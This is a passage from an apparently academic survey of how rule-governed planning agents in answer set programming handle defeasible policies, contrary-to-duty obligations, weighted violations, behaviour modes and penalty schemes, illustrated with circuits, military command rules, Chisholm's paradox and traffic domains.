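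The condition can also prevent the agent from acting in time. If preventing the harm requires violating the policy five steps in advance, the agent has no plan at that point, and later it is too late. This form can't express a lasting danger without a known date. Both cases depend on the last step at which a violation would still help, and finding that step requires further planning.

Hawaii's statute also restricts the defence for people who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency, or who were careless in judging that they had to break the law. An agent could be careless in judging necessity if it searched too short a horizon or relied on an explanation it could easily have tested. It could also cause an emergency itself, because it plans for one goal at a time, and its plan for the first may leave it unable to reach the next without a violation. A designer could withhold the licence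 in such cases, but the agent would then have to work out what it could have done differently in the past, and the planning program covers only what it can do from now on.

#### The duty to return

The prisoners in *Bailey* lost their case because they had stayed away. The U.S. Supreme Court treated escape as an offence that continues as long as the prisoner is free. To plead duress or necessity, an escapee therefore has to present evidence of a genuine effort to return to custody as soon as it "had lost its coercive force". Separate licences for future steps have a similar effect, because they require the agent to end a violation once its goal no longer depends on the violation.

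Justice Blackmun, in a dissent that Justice Brennan joined, objected that conditions in the jail had not improved. He thought it too much to demand that the prisoners go straight back to the conditions they had fled.

In a planning program, whether an escapee must return to jail would depend on how the designer writes the goal. The circuit's goal only has to hold at one step. If the escapee's goal were likewise to be safe at some step, the agent would have to return after one safe step, because each further step outside would need another licence. If the goal were to be safe at every step from then on, and the jail remained dangerous, the agent would never have to return.

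## Exceptions, violations and what is owed afterwards

The escapees in *Bailey* had a duty to return because the law against escape still applied to them while they were free. If that law had contained an exception for dangerous jails, they would have broken no law by leaving and had nothing to put right. Writers on norms use "defeasible" for both situations, although the two call for different programs.

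### Cancelled norms and broken norms

Policy p1 again says that both switches should not be closed at the same time. Suppose a designer decides that it doesn't apply during maintenance:

```
← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S), not maintenance.
```

This is a rule with exceptions, like the regular rule that let the agent skip lunch after any big breakfast. An agent that closes both switches during maintenance breaks no policy under this rule, but under the defeasible version, which has "not can_violate(p1)" in the same place, it breaks a policy that still applies.

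Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, name the two cases separately. In overridden defeasibility, another conditional obligation cancels the first one. In factual defeasibility, a violation overshadows an obligation, which remains in force but no longer determines what to do next. In *DefDiode* (1995), Tan and van der Torre distinguish the cases by ordering situations both by how ideal they are and by how normal they are. A maintenance day with both switches closed is unusual but no worse than any other day, while an ordinary day with both switches closed is worse.

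A solver has no such pair of orderings. The two constraints have the same form, and the only difference is that "maintenance" comes from an ordinary fact, while can_violate(p1) comes from a cr-rule.

### A language for permissions and obligations

Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, defined a language for norms that change with the state of the world. Its name is AOPL, short for Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, and its "defeasible" rules are rules with exceptions. A "policy" in AOPL is a whole collection of rules, which take these forms:

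```
permitted(e) if cond          d: normally permitted(e) if cond
¬permitted(e) if cond         d: normally ¬permitted(e) if cond
obl(h) if cond                d: normally obl(h) if cond
¬obl(h) if cond               d: normally ¬obl(h) if cond

prefer(di, dj)
```

Here e is a single action, and h is either an action or the negation of one, so obl(¬e) obliges the agent to refrain from e. The rules on the left are strict, while those on the right have a label d and allow exceptions. The last form gives one "normally" rule priority over another.

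Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, restates the translation into answer set programming. A strict rule becomes an ordinary rule with the same head and body. A "normally" rule gets two extra conditions:

```
permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not ¬permitted(e).
```

The rule therefore permits e unless there is an exception to d or a reason to believe that e is forbidden. The priority prefer(di,dj) creates an exception to dj whenever the condition of di holds:

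```
ab(dj) ← condi.
```

Inclezan's paper has ab(di) here, which would disable the rule that is supposed to take precedence, but a second translation in the same paper has the labels in the right places.

CR-Prolog also has a predicate called prefer, which is easy to confuse with AOPL's. In AOPL, the preferred rule is the norm that stays in force, whereas in CR-Prolog the preferred cr-rule is the one that allows an agent to break the less important norm. A designer who moves a ranking from one language to the other therefore has to reverse it.

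### The colonel's mission

Inclezan takes an example from Gelfond and Lobo. A military officer may not command a mission that he authorized, but a colonel may. If both rules are strict, they contradict each other for a colonel who has authorized a mission, and the program has no answer set. Gelfond and Lobo therefore treat both as "normally" rules:

```
d1(C,M): normally ¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)
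d2(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)
```

For a colonel c who has authorized mission m, both conditions hold. Leaving out conditions that are true and the exceptions that nothing yet supports, the translation comes down to

```
¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) ← not permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).
permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) ← not ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).
```

This program has the same structure as the one with p and q at the start, so it has two answer sets. In one the colonel may take command, and in the other he may not. Adding prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M)) makes ab(d1(c,m)) true, which removes the prohibition. Only one answer set then remains, in which the colonel may take command.

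Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if its program has at least one answer set in every state, and categorical if it has exactly one in every state. The colonel's rules are consistent without the priority, and adding the priority makes them categorical.

They also grade actions. An action is strongly compliant if every answer set permits it, and non-compliant if every answer set forbids it. It is weakly compliant if the program doesn't entail that it is forbidden, meaning that at least one answer set lacks the prohibition. The table applies these grades to taking command of mission m:

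| Officer | What the answer sets contain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Captain who authorized m | A prohibition | Non-compliant |
| Captain who did not authorize m | Neither a permission nor a prohibition | Weakly compliant |
| Colonel who authorized m, no priority | A permission in one, a prohibition in the other | Weakly compliant |
| Colonel who authorized m, with priority | A permission | Strongly compliant |

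If the policy is consistent, every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant. But the weak grade covers two different cases. In the second row, no rule applies to the captain, which Inclezan calls underspecification. In the third row, two rules apply to the colonel and conflict, which Inclezan calls ambiguity.

Compliance with obligations has one grade. The agent complies if it performs every action it is obliged to perform and none it is obliged to avoid.

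The definitions leave a gap when an agent does several things at once. A compound action is non-compliant only if every action in it is forbidden, and weakly compliant only if none is. If an officer takes command of a forbidden mission while doing something harmless, the compound action is therefore neither. A planner that rejects only non-compliant events would accept it, so the planner should check each elementary action separately.

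### Strict rules that an agent can break

AOPL's distinction between strict and "normally" rules concerns only when a rule applies. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, state that an agent can violate either kind. Their example is a self-driving car with a strict duty not to cross an intersection on a red light and a "normally" rule against speeding. They attach penalties to both rules so a planner can choose among plans that break rules. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, warn that a strict prohibition in AOPL marks an action as forbidden but, unlike an ASP constraint, doesn't discard the answer sets in which the agent performs it.

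A norm can thus have exceptions or not, and independently of that, a designer can let the agent break it or not:

| | No exceptions (AOPL: strict) | Exceptions (AOPL: defeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | Never replace a good bulb | Never replace a good bulb, except during maintenance |
| Defeasible policy | Don't have both switches closed if at all possible | The same, except during maintenance, when the agent may close both freely |

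To get all four combinations, a designer can let AOPL rules decide which actions are forbidden at each step and add a constraint that enforces the result:

```
← occurs(A,S), ¬permitted(A,S), not can_violate(A,S).

r(A,S): can_violate(A,S) +← .
```

An exception now prevents the program from deriving ¬permitted(A,S), so the agent needs no licence. If the prohibition applies, the agent can break it only with the cr-rule. Deleting the cr-rule makes every prohibition strict in the sense of the table's top row, including those AOPL marks as "normally".

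This combination makes ambiguity dangerous. If the colonel's rules have no priority and his goal requires him to take command, the constraint discards the answer set that forbids this and keeps the one that permits it. The agent reaches its goal without using a cr-rule, so the ambiguous prohibition doesn't restrain it. Tummala and Inclezan avoid this problem by assuming categorical policies, and they regard ambiguity in a policy as a sign of flawed design.

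### When one rule requires what another forbids

Inclezan adds to the military example a rule that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it. If a captain has authorized a mission and is then ordered to command it, the AOPL program derives both obl(assume_comm(c,m)) and ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)). The program remains consistent because obl and permitted are separate predicates that the language does not connect, but the captain breaks a rule whether or not he takes command.

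Earlier work by Meyer and Inclezan made the program inconsistent in such a case, leaving it with no answer set and therefore no information about which rules conflicted. Inclezan's 2023 framework instead reports the two rules to the person who wrote them, along with their original English wording. It represents each rule as an object with a label, a head and a list of conditions, so the program can hold two contradictory conclusions and identify their sources.

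The framework assigns an urgency to each kind of clash between permissions and obligations:

| Urgency | Obligation | Permission | Can the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | To do e | e is forbidden | No |
| 2 | To refrain from e | e is permitted | Yes, by refraining |
| 3 | To do e | No rule settles it | Yes, by doing e |

Only the first kind forces a breach. A policy that obliges the agent both to perform an action and to refrain from it also forces one, and Inclezan defines this case separately. The 2023 paper proves properties of the framework but leaves building a usable system to future work, so it does not test whether policy authors find the reports helpful.

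The captain's case shows that a violation can be necessary for reasons unrelated to the agent's goal. If both norms are strict policies, he has no plan for any goal. If both are defeasible, a licence for either one restores consistency, and `prefer` can determine which one he breaks.

A designer could also resolve the conflict by making one norm an exception to the other. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) describes three common ways to choose which norm prevails: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. In its example, a sister said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables". The new request is both more recent and more specific, so it creates an exception to the earlier ban.

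However, a rule can lose its specificity when it is encoded. In English, the colonel's rule is about colonels who authorized the mission, so it is more specific than the rule about officers in general. The encoded rule d2 keeps only the condition colonel(C). Neither encoded condition includes the other, so a program that compared them would not give d2 priority.

The choice between an exception and a licence matters most after the captain has acted. If the order creates an exception, he did nothing wrong in taking command, but if it gives him a licence, he broke a rule and may now have to do something about it.

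### Chisholm's neighbour

An agent can owe something after a violation only if it is able to commit one. Craven's *Policies, Norms and Actions* distinguishes norms from policies on this point: "Norms regulate, policies regiment". In Craven's usage, a policy determines whether a system carries out a requested action, while a norm sets a standard that the system may fail to meet. A strict policy in an agent's planning program regiments the agent's choices, so the agent cannot violate it. A defeasible policy can be violated, which allows for contrary-to-duty obligations, those that come into force because the agent has violated another obligation.

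The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in 1963. With a man called Jones, it runs as follows:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The four statements are consistent in ordinary English, and none follows from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both their consistency and their independence. Olson and colleagues explain that in this logic, "it ought to be that p" means that p is true in every ideal world. Statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones goes and tells his neighbours in every ideal world, so he ought to tell them. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them. The logic doesn't allow both obligations, because then no world could be ideal.

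Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help. If statement 2 becomes "if he goes, then he ought to tell them", it follows from the fact that he doesn't go. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows from his duty to go. The underlying problem is that Jones goes in every ideal world, so the ideal worlds don't determine what he should do when he stays at home.

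Van der Torre and Tan argue that an adequate analysis has to distinguish cancelling a duty from overshadowing it. Jones's duty to go is overshadowed when he stays at home. He still ought to have gone, but the remaining question is whether to tell the neighbours. They draw the distinction because treating his absence as an exception to statement 1, to escape the paradox, would cancel the duty as soon as he stayed at home, and he would have done nothing wrong.

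Van der Torre and Tan's *Contextual Deontic Logic* writes obligations in the form "this should be the case if that is the case, unless something else is". They compare the "unless" part to the justification in a default rule, which a reasoner must be able to assume before drawing the rule's conclusion. They claim that the logic solves only certain aspects of the contrary-to-duty paradoxes.

### Reparation chains

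Defeasible deontic logic, a family of rule-based logics, writes an obligation and its substitutes as a chain. The chain α ⊗ β ⊗ γ makes α obligatory. If the agent violates α, then β becomes obligatory, and if it violates β as well, γ does. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, in *Contextual Agent Deliberation in Defeasible Logic*, illustrate this with Tolkien's Frodo, who has to take the ring of power to Mordor:

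```
OBL Mordor ⇒OBL DestroyRing ⊗ LeaveMiddleEarth
```

If Frodo is obliged to go to Mordor, he is obliged to destroy the ring. If he fails to destroy it, he is obliged to leave Middle Earth.

*Contextual Deliberation of Cognitive Agents in Defeasible Logic*, by Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, gives three conditions for deriving an element of a chain as an obligation: the rule applies, every earlier element of the chain has failed, and a stronger rule overrides any applicable rule for the opposite. An opposing rule of equal or unranked strength therefore blocks the derivation. The first element has no earlier ones, so its derivation doesn't depend on what Frodo did. After he has failed to destroy the ring, Frodo's rule, taken alone, therefore yields both the duty to leave and the duty to destroy the ring, which is overshadowed but still present.

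The same logic handles exceptions with a different device, a superiority relation between rules. When two rules conflict, this relation determines which one prevails, and the losing rule produces no obligation.

In CR-Prolog2, the ordered disjunction A × B expresses a choice between options. The agent takes A if possible and otherwise B, and if it takes B, it owes nothing for not doing A. A two-element chain looks much the same, but there B is due because the agent failed to do A.

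### Adding a duty to a licence

The standard encoding of a defeasible policy does not specify what the agent must do after a violation. Only the constraint and the cr-rule mention can_violate(p1), so an agent that breaks p1 to reach its goal does not have to report the violation, repair the damage or apologise.

A designer can use the atom as a trigger. Chisholm's example then becomes a short program:

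```
go or ¬go.
tell or ¬tell.

← ¬go, not can_violate(p1).
← go, ¬tell.
← can_violate(p1), tell.

r(p1): can_violate(p1) +← .
```

The regular rules have one answer set, in which Jones goes and tells his neighbours. If the road is closed, the designer adds the constraint "← go.", which leaves the regular rules with no answer set. The solver then applies r(p1), and the third constraint takes effect. In the only answer set, Jones stays at home and doesn't tell them.

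No paradox arises, because the constraints restrict what Jones does and never derive a statement about what he ought to do, so the program can't express that he should have gone. It also doesn't distinguish between Jones refusing to go and his road being closed. In both cases the designer has to enter his absence as a fixed fact, and the solver then finds the violation necessary.

In the circuit, a duty to report might look like this:

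```
reported(p1) ← occurs(report(p1),S),
               holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S).

← can_violate(p1), not reported(p1).
```

If the agent uses the licence, it must now report the violation while both switches are closed. Suppose its goal is to have both bulbs lit at once. With a horizon of three steps, it unlocks both switches at step 0, flips both at step 1 and reports at step 2. With a horizon of two, the switches are closed only when the plan ends, which leaves no step for the report. The program then has no answer set, so the reporting requirement, which the designer added as a consequence of the violation, makes the violation impossible.

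The duty to report can be defeasible too:

```
← can_violate(p1), not reported(p1), not can_violate(p1r).

r(p1r): can_violate(p1r) +← .
```

This constraint replaces the previous one. With a horizon of three, the agent needs only the licence for p1, so it reports. With a horizon of two, it needs both licences and closes the switches without reporting. The program now behaves like a reparation chain, in which each later duty takes effect when the agent breaks the one before it. The designer must not rank the two cr-rules against each other, because CR-Prolog forbids applying two ranked cr-rules together.

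An agent should not skip the report merely because its plan has ended. The control loop can store the unfulfilled duty and make it the agent's next goal. This also works for duties that take longer than any one plan, such as paying for damage.

A licence isn't quite the same thing as a breach, either. With the original encoding, an answer set contains can_violate(p1) only if its plan really breaks p1. But if the policy covers only future steps, a violation already under way at the current step needs no licence and so triggers no duty. The designer can cover this case by deriving the breach from the conduct itself:

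```
violated(p1) ← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S).
```

Any duty can then depend on violated(p1). The atom also gives the operator an explicit record that the agent broke the policy, which the licence alone doesn't provide. If the policy has an exception for maintenance, the rule also needs the condition "not maintenance". Otherwise, the agent would have to report conduct that didn't break the policy.

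### Deontic logic inside answer set programming

Several groups have brought obligations into ASP without cr-rules. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use weak constraints to model the defeasibility of obligations. In that style, Jones's duties could become

```
:~ ¬go. [1@2]
:~ go, ¬tell. [1@1]
:~ ¬go, tell. [1@1]
```

where "1@2" stands for a weight of 1 at priority level 2, and the two rules that generate the choices stay as before. If the road is open, Jones goes and tells his neighbours at no cost. If it is closed, he incurs the cost at level 2 whatever he does, and he avoids a further cost at level 1 by not telling them. The solver reports that remaining cost with the answer set, so a trace of the broken duty survives.

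*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents obligations, prohibitions and permissions with constraints that apply only under a condition. The paper uses these constraints to model a contrary-to-duty paradox and the obligation to return a borrowed car. The constraint for p1 is also conditional, but its condition depends on whether the agent can find a compliant plan.

According to Merhout and Inclezan, Pedro Cabalar and colleagues extend the logic beneath ASP with explicit operators for obligation and permission. Programs in the resulting formalism, deontic equilibrium logic, can be compiled into ordinary ASP. Merhout and Inclezan contrast this with AOPL, which leaves the logic unchanged and represents norms as predicates over actions and states. They chose AOPL for their own agents because it lets them describe policies at a higher level of abstraction than ASP does.

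### Bringing a learned agent back into line

All of these methods assume an agent that plans with the norms in its program. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) deals with an agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error and never learned the norm. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the learned rule that selects an action in each state, so the paper's term "policy fix" means a correction to the agent's behaviour. Retraining the agent with the new norm could take too long while it is in operation, so an ASP program plans its next actions to avoid further violations.

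Suppose somebody notices at time t that the agent is violating a norm Φ. A policy fix is a new rule of behaviour π′ that minimizes

max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s_t′, t′), summed over all t′ > t

where σ ranges over the courses of events that could follow, s_t′ is the state at time t′, and p is the penalty for violating the norm in that state. The fix thus minimizes the total penalty in the worst case. Among equally good candidates, it stays as close as possible to the actions that the agent learned to prefer. Adam and Eiter call the fix strict if the worst-case penalty is zero. A utility-based fix weighs the expected reward against the penalty, so the agent still has a plan when no strict fix exists.

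Finding a complete fix generally takes too much computation, so the program plans only k steps ahead and then plans again. One part of the program generates a sequence of actions, and another checks it against everything the environment might do. The encoding accepts a sequence only if no behaviour of the environment leads to a violation, or adds a penalty for each step at which some behaviour does. An ordinary constraint wouldn't be enough for this check, because the solver could satisfy it by choosing environment behaviour that avoids violations.

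Adam and Eiter tested utility-based fixes in two grid games. In Gardener, the agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and the new norm forbids killing the plants and frogs in its way. In Pacman, the "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, although the game rewards it. The table gives averages for the largest grid in each game, with the program taking account of cells up to five away from the agent:

| | Learned behaviour alone | Fix, one step ahead | Fix, six steps ahead |
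|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener without frogs: plants killed | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Gardener with frogs: plants and frogs killed | 6.80 | 3.02 | 1.68 |
| Pacman: ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Pacman: games won | 81% | 78% | 88% |
| Pacman: score | 2,581 | 2,023 | 2,212 |

Looking one step ahead amounts to an earlier method by Neufeld and colleagues, which checks each action against the norms just before the agent performs it. This was nearly enough in Pacman but left many violations in Gardener, presumably because such an agent can walk into a place where every way out leads over a plant. A short horizon makes violations unavoidable here, as it does in the circuit.

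Planning further ahead took longer. In Pacman, the average time for a fix stayed within 54 milliseconds, which is fast enough for play. In Gardener with frogs, each step took about 6.5 seconds when planning six steps ahead. Reducing the program's view from five cells to three cut the time to 1.4 seconds, and the agent killed slightly fewer plants and frogs.

A third test used a network router whose cache held 18 items. One norm forbade it to keep news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade it to delete government content less than 20 steps old. Across five scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370, and violations of the government content norm fell from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where there were enough requests for government content to fill the cache. Adam and Eiter conclude that some violations were necessary there. The router's rate of successful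 lookups fell in only one scenario.

In all of these comparisons, the baseline was an agent with no information about the norm, so large improvements were to be expected. Adam and Eiter didn't compare the fixes with an agent retrained to follow the norm. They also assumed that the violation triggering the fix had already occurred, and the program guided the agent from the start of each run. The tests therefore measure how well the agent follows a new norm more than how it recovers from a particular violation.

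The sum in the definition starts after time t, so it does not include the breach that prompted the fix. A Pacman that has eaten a ghost has to stop eating ghosts, but it does not have to make amends for the one it ate. To require amends, a designer would have to write a further norm whose condition is the earlier violation, and Adam and Eiter's experiments contain no such norm.

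## Choosing among plans that break rules

When no compliant plan exists, the agent must choose among plans that break at least one rule. With cr-rules, it chooses by comparing licences. A designer can instead assign a weight to each violation, give the agent a general attitude towards rules, or attach penalty points to each rule. Some of these methods also let the agent break a rule when a compliant plan exists, which a defeasible policy doesn't allow.

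### A weak constraint for the circuit

With a weak constraint, the solver may violate a policy at a price. For the policy against having both switches closed, a designer can write the first of these lines, and the second charges for each action:

```
:~ holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S). [1@2,p1]
:~ occurs(A,S). [1@1,A,S]
```

The policy is on the higher level, so the number of actions only breaks ties between plans with the same policy penalty. The terms after the level determine what counts as one violation. With p1 there, the agent incurs the penalty once for the whole plan, however many steps break the rule. With S instead, it would incur the penalty for every step at which both switches are closed.

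Suppose again that sw2 starts closed and sw1 open, both are locked, and the agent wants b1 lit. The agent may perform one action per step and has a horizon of four steps.

| Plan | Cost at level 2 (policy) | Cost at level 1 (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock and flip sw1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlock and flip sw2, then unlock and flip sw1 | 0 | 4 |

The solver returns the compliant four-step plan, as would the program with the cr-rule. If sw2 is jammed, only the two-step plan is possible, and both programs return it. The two methods agree here because compliance ranks above plan length. With a horizon of two or three steps, both return a plan that breaks the policy, so weak constraints don't remove the dependence on the horizon.

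If the designer swaps the levels, the agent chooses the two-step plan and breaks the policy merely to save two steps. A planner with cr-rules does the same when it searches for the shortest plan first.

The designer can also put both costs on the same level and give the policy a weight of w. The two-step plan then costs w + 2 and the compliant plan costs 4, so the agent complies only if w is greater than 2. A weight of 4 makes the agent accept up to three extra actions to avoid a violation. Cr-rules can't express this compromise directly.

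### Least cost and minimal violation

Minimizing cost can also pick a different plan when every plan breaks something. Suppose that breaking p1 costs 5, breaking p2 or p3 costs 2 each, and the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Policies it breaks | Number of violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p1 | 1 | 5 |
| b | p2, p3 | 2 | 4 |
| c | p1, p2 | 2 | 7 |

Comparing the violations by inclusion leaves plans a and b, because plan c breaks every rule that plan a breaks and also p2. Counting the violations leaves only plan a, and minimizing the cost leaves only plan b.

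If all the weights are positive, a plan whose broken policies have the lowest total weight is also minimal by inclusion, because a plan that broke only some of those policies would have a lower total. The weights therefore serve to choose among the plans that are minimal by inclusion. The result is sensitive to small changes in the weights. If p1 had a weight of 3 instead of 5, the agent would choose plan a.

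### What cr-rules add

Ordinary answer set programming cannot compute the best or preferred solutions, so Balduccini argues for using cr-rules in the Shuttle planner. Weak constraints remove the same limitation, and he acknowledges that other extensions of the language can give similar results. He recommends CR-Prolog as a simple, elegant and flexible way to improve plans.

On simplicity, weak constraints do at least as well, since one line replaces a constraint and a cr-rule. To test flexibility, consider his ranking of computer commands against the crossfeed, which depends on whether the Shuttle's computer is reliable. A designer can reproduce it by letting the level depend on the same condition:

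```
level(xfeed,3) ← computer_reliable.
level(ccs,2) ← computer_reliable.

level(xfeed,2) ← ¬computer_reliable.
level(ccs,3) ← ¬computer_reliable.

:~ uses(V,R,T), level(V,L). [1@L,V,R,T]
```

Here uses(V,R,T) means that subsystem R uses method V at step T, and the worse violation has the higher level. The weak constraint works as long as the program contains a fact about the computer. Without such a fact, neither method has a level, so the constraint never takes effect and the planner can use both methods without penalty. With cr-rules, the planner would only lose the ranking, and both policies would stay in force. The designer of the weak constraint has to add default levels for this case.

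Levels also stop the planner from opening the crossfeed just to save a few switch flips, which USA-Smart could do. If the crossfeed is on a higher level than ordinary actions, the planner won't open it to save flips, however many it would save.

The methods differ most when preferences conflict, as in the Shuttle example where CR-Prolog returns no plan and leaves the choice to the controllers. One plan uses the OMS feed and computer commands, and the other uses the crossfeed after a switch repair. Suppose the designer gives a weight of 1 to the crossfeed and to commands, which the controllers prefer, and 2 to the OMS feed and to repairs. Each plan then has a total weight of 3, and the solver, which minimizes the total, can return either. If the designer raises the OMS feed to 3, the solver returns the crossfeed plan. If the designer raises repairs to 3 instead, it returns the OMS plan. All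 three sets of weights respect both preferences, so the designer's choice of weights can decide between two plans that the controllers haven't ranked.

Cr-rules are useful when some violations are incomparable and someone is available to resolve conflicts. Weak constraints are better for an agent that must act alone, because they always give it a plan if one exists. They also let the agent skip both lunch and dinner when it has no time for either, whereas ranked cr-rules forbid skipping both.

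Tummala and Inclezan raise two other objections to writing policies directly as weak constraints. They prefer the policy language AOPL because it has tools for detecting ambiguous or inconsistent rules and lets one rule override another. They also think weak constraints would make it difficult to tell which rules an agent broke. The first objection is reasonable, although it applies equally to cr-rules. The second is less convincing, because a designer can name the policy in the weak constraint, as with p1 above, or derive an atom such as violated(p1). Tummala and Inclezan's own planner also uses weak constraints, applying them to atoms that name the broken rule.

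### An agent that does its best to comply

A designer may prefer to give an agent one attitude towards all the rules rather than set a penalty for breaking each one. *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) introduced an architecture with a range of such attitudes, called behaviour modes. It builds on an earlier agent, a successor to AAA, that keeps its plans from one round of the control loop to the next. That earlier agent could only ignore policies or treat every forbidden action as impossible.

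In APIA, the agent's controller replaces a goal f with policy_compliant(f), which holds only if the agent reaches f with a sufficient degree of compliance. A forbidden action makes this goal unreachable unless the agent performs a special "ignore" action at the same time:

| Ignore action | What it waives |
|---|---|
| ignore_neg_permitted(a) | A rule forbids a |
| ignore_not_permitted(a) | No rule explicitly permits a |
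| ignore_obl(a) | The agent should do a but doesn't |
| ignore_obl(neg(a)) | The agent should not do a but does |

These actions work much like licences with one cr-rule for each action and step. The modes differ in which of these actions the agent may use and whether the solver minimizes their number. In "subordinate" mode, the agent never waives a prohibition or an obligation, so all of its policies are strict. In "utilitarian" mode, it ignores all policies. In "best effort" mode, it may waive any policy, but the solver uses as few waivers as possible.

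Best effort matches a defeasible policy for obligations but is stricter for permissions, because the agent also avoids actions that no rule mentions if it can find a plan made up of explicitly permitted ones. The mode "subordinate when possible" lacks this extra requirement, so it is the closer match for permissions.

Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes with an agent, Alice, who wants to greet Bob in his office. She may greet him if he isn't working, but if he is, she may do so only after knocking. On her way she sees that he is working. In best effort mode, she makes a new plan that includes knocking. In utilitarian mode, she walks in and greets him without knocking.

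In a second version, Bob is Alice's supervisor, and a rule forbids greeting a supervisor who is working, so Alice no longer has a compliant plan. In the most cautious mode, "paranoid", she gives up the goal and waits until the situation changes. In best effort mode, she waives the prohibition and greets him.

APIA treats all past actions as compliant, so an agent that had to break a rule can comply from then on. This has the same effect as limiting a defeasible policy to future steps. However, APIA's modes are coarser than cr-rules, because a controller can make duties to act defeasible and duties to refrain strict, or the reverse, but can't make one prohibition strict and another defeasible.

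### Safe, Normal and Risky agents

In 2023, Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan defined three modes by what an agent optimizes. As Tummala and Inclezan describe them, the order is as follows:

| Mode | Rule-breaking actions | Optimized first | Optimized second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Never | Highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions | Shortest plan |
| Normal | Never | Shortest plan | Highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions |
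| Risky | Allowed | Shortest plan | Nothing |

None of these is a defeasible policy. Safe and Normal agents have no plan to follow when every plan breaks a rule, and a Risky agent breaks rules whenever that makes the plan shorter.

*A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala) extends the idea to five modes and adds a small language in which a controller can define others. Its "lazy" agent comes closer to a defeasible policy. The agent must meet its obligations but may perform forbidden actions. It first minimizes the percentage of its actions that are forbidden, then the length of the plan. If a compliant plan exists, the lowest percentage is zero, so the agent complies.

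If no compliant plan exists, the percentage of forbidden actions is a poor measure. Suppose the only route to the goal takes two moves, one of them forbidden, so the percentage is 50%. If the agent first walks back and forth through permitted doors for eight moves, the percentage drops to 10%. The lazy agent ranks the longer plan higher, although both plans break the same rule. Minimizing the number of forbidden actions would avoid this.

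The experiments couldn't reveal the problem because the lazy agent had a compliant plan available in all eleven traffic scenarios. The "cautious" agent, which never breaks a rule, found a plan in every one. In nine of the scenarios, complying with the rules made plans one to three steps longer than those of the "non-conforming" agent, which considers only plan length.

Maximizing the percentage of explicitly permitted actions causes a similar problem. In one scenario, set in a building with locked doors, the cautious agent took ten actions when four would have been enough. It unnecessarily unlocked a door because a rule explicitly permitted this. The paranoid agent, which performs only explicitly permitted actions, found no plan in the traffic domain because traffic rules are mostly prohibitions.

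### Changing the mode during a plan

*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes an agent whose behavior mode a human controller can change while it is carrying out a plan, for example when a rescue becomes urgent. The agent then makes a new plan from that step on. It keeps a record of its earlier actions and evaluates each by the mode in force when it was performed.

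In one example, a robot should mine gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a grid of nine locations. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. In Risky mode it ignores both the risks and the order.

| Mode | Actions needed in one scenario |
|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 14 |
| Normal throughout | 12 |
| Risky throughout | 7 |
| Safe, then Normal from step 3, then Risky from step 7 | 10 |

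The robot can't foresee a change of mode, so Glaze and Inclezan divide its goal into subgoals, one for each ore. In another scenario, the silver is in a medium-risk location. The robot, in Safe mode, collects the gold and then waits until the controller switches it to Normal mode.

With a defeasible policy, the solver itself would allow the violation after finding that no compliant plan reaches the silver. Here the controller decides. The controller may know things that the model omits, but the robot stands idle if nobody is watching. Each change of mode also requires another run of the solver. In a building with nine rooms, plans in a single mode took about 7 to 10 seconds, and plans with one change took about 13 to 16.

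### Penalty points for each rule

Modes treat every forbidden action alike, so to a Risky agent, driving slightly too fast is as acceptable as driving past people on a crossing. Tummala and Inclezan therefore extended AOPL with penalties. Their language, AOPL-P, gives every rule a label and adds statements of the form

```
penalty(r,p) if cond
```

which charge p points when the agent breaks rule r and the condition holds. In their Traffic Norms domain, a self-driving car moves between 14 locations under 11 rules. Rule r1 normally forbids exceeding a speed limit below 55 mph by more than 5 mph. Its penalty depends on the excess, where S is the car's speed and S1 the limit between locations L1 and L2:

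```
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1),1) if S-S1 < 10
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1),2) if S-S1 >= 10, S-S1 < 20
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1),3) if S-S1 >= 20
```

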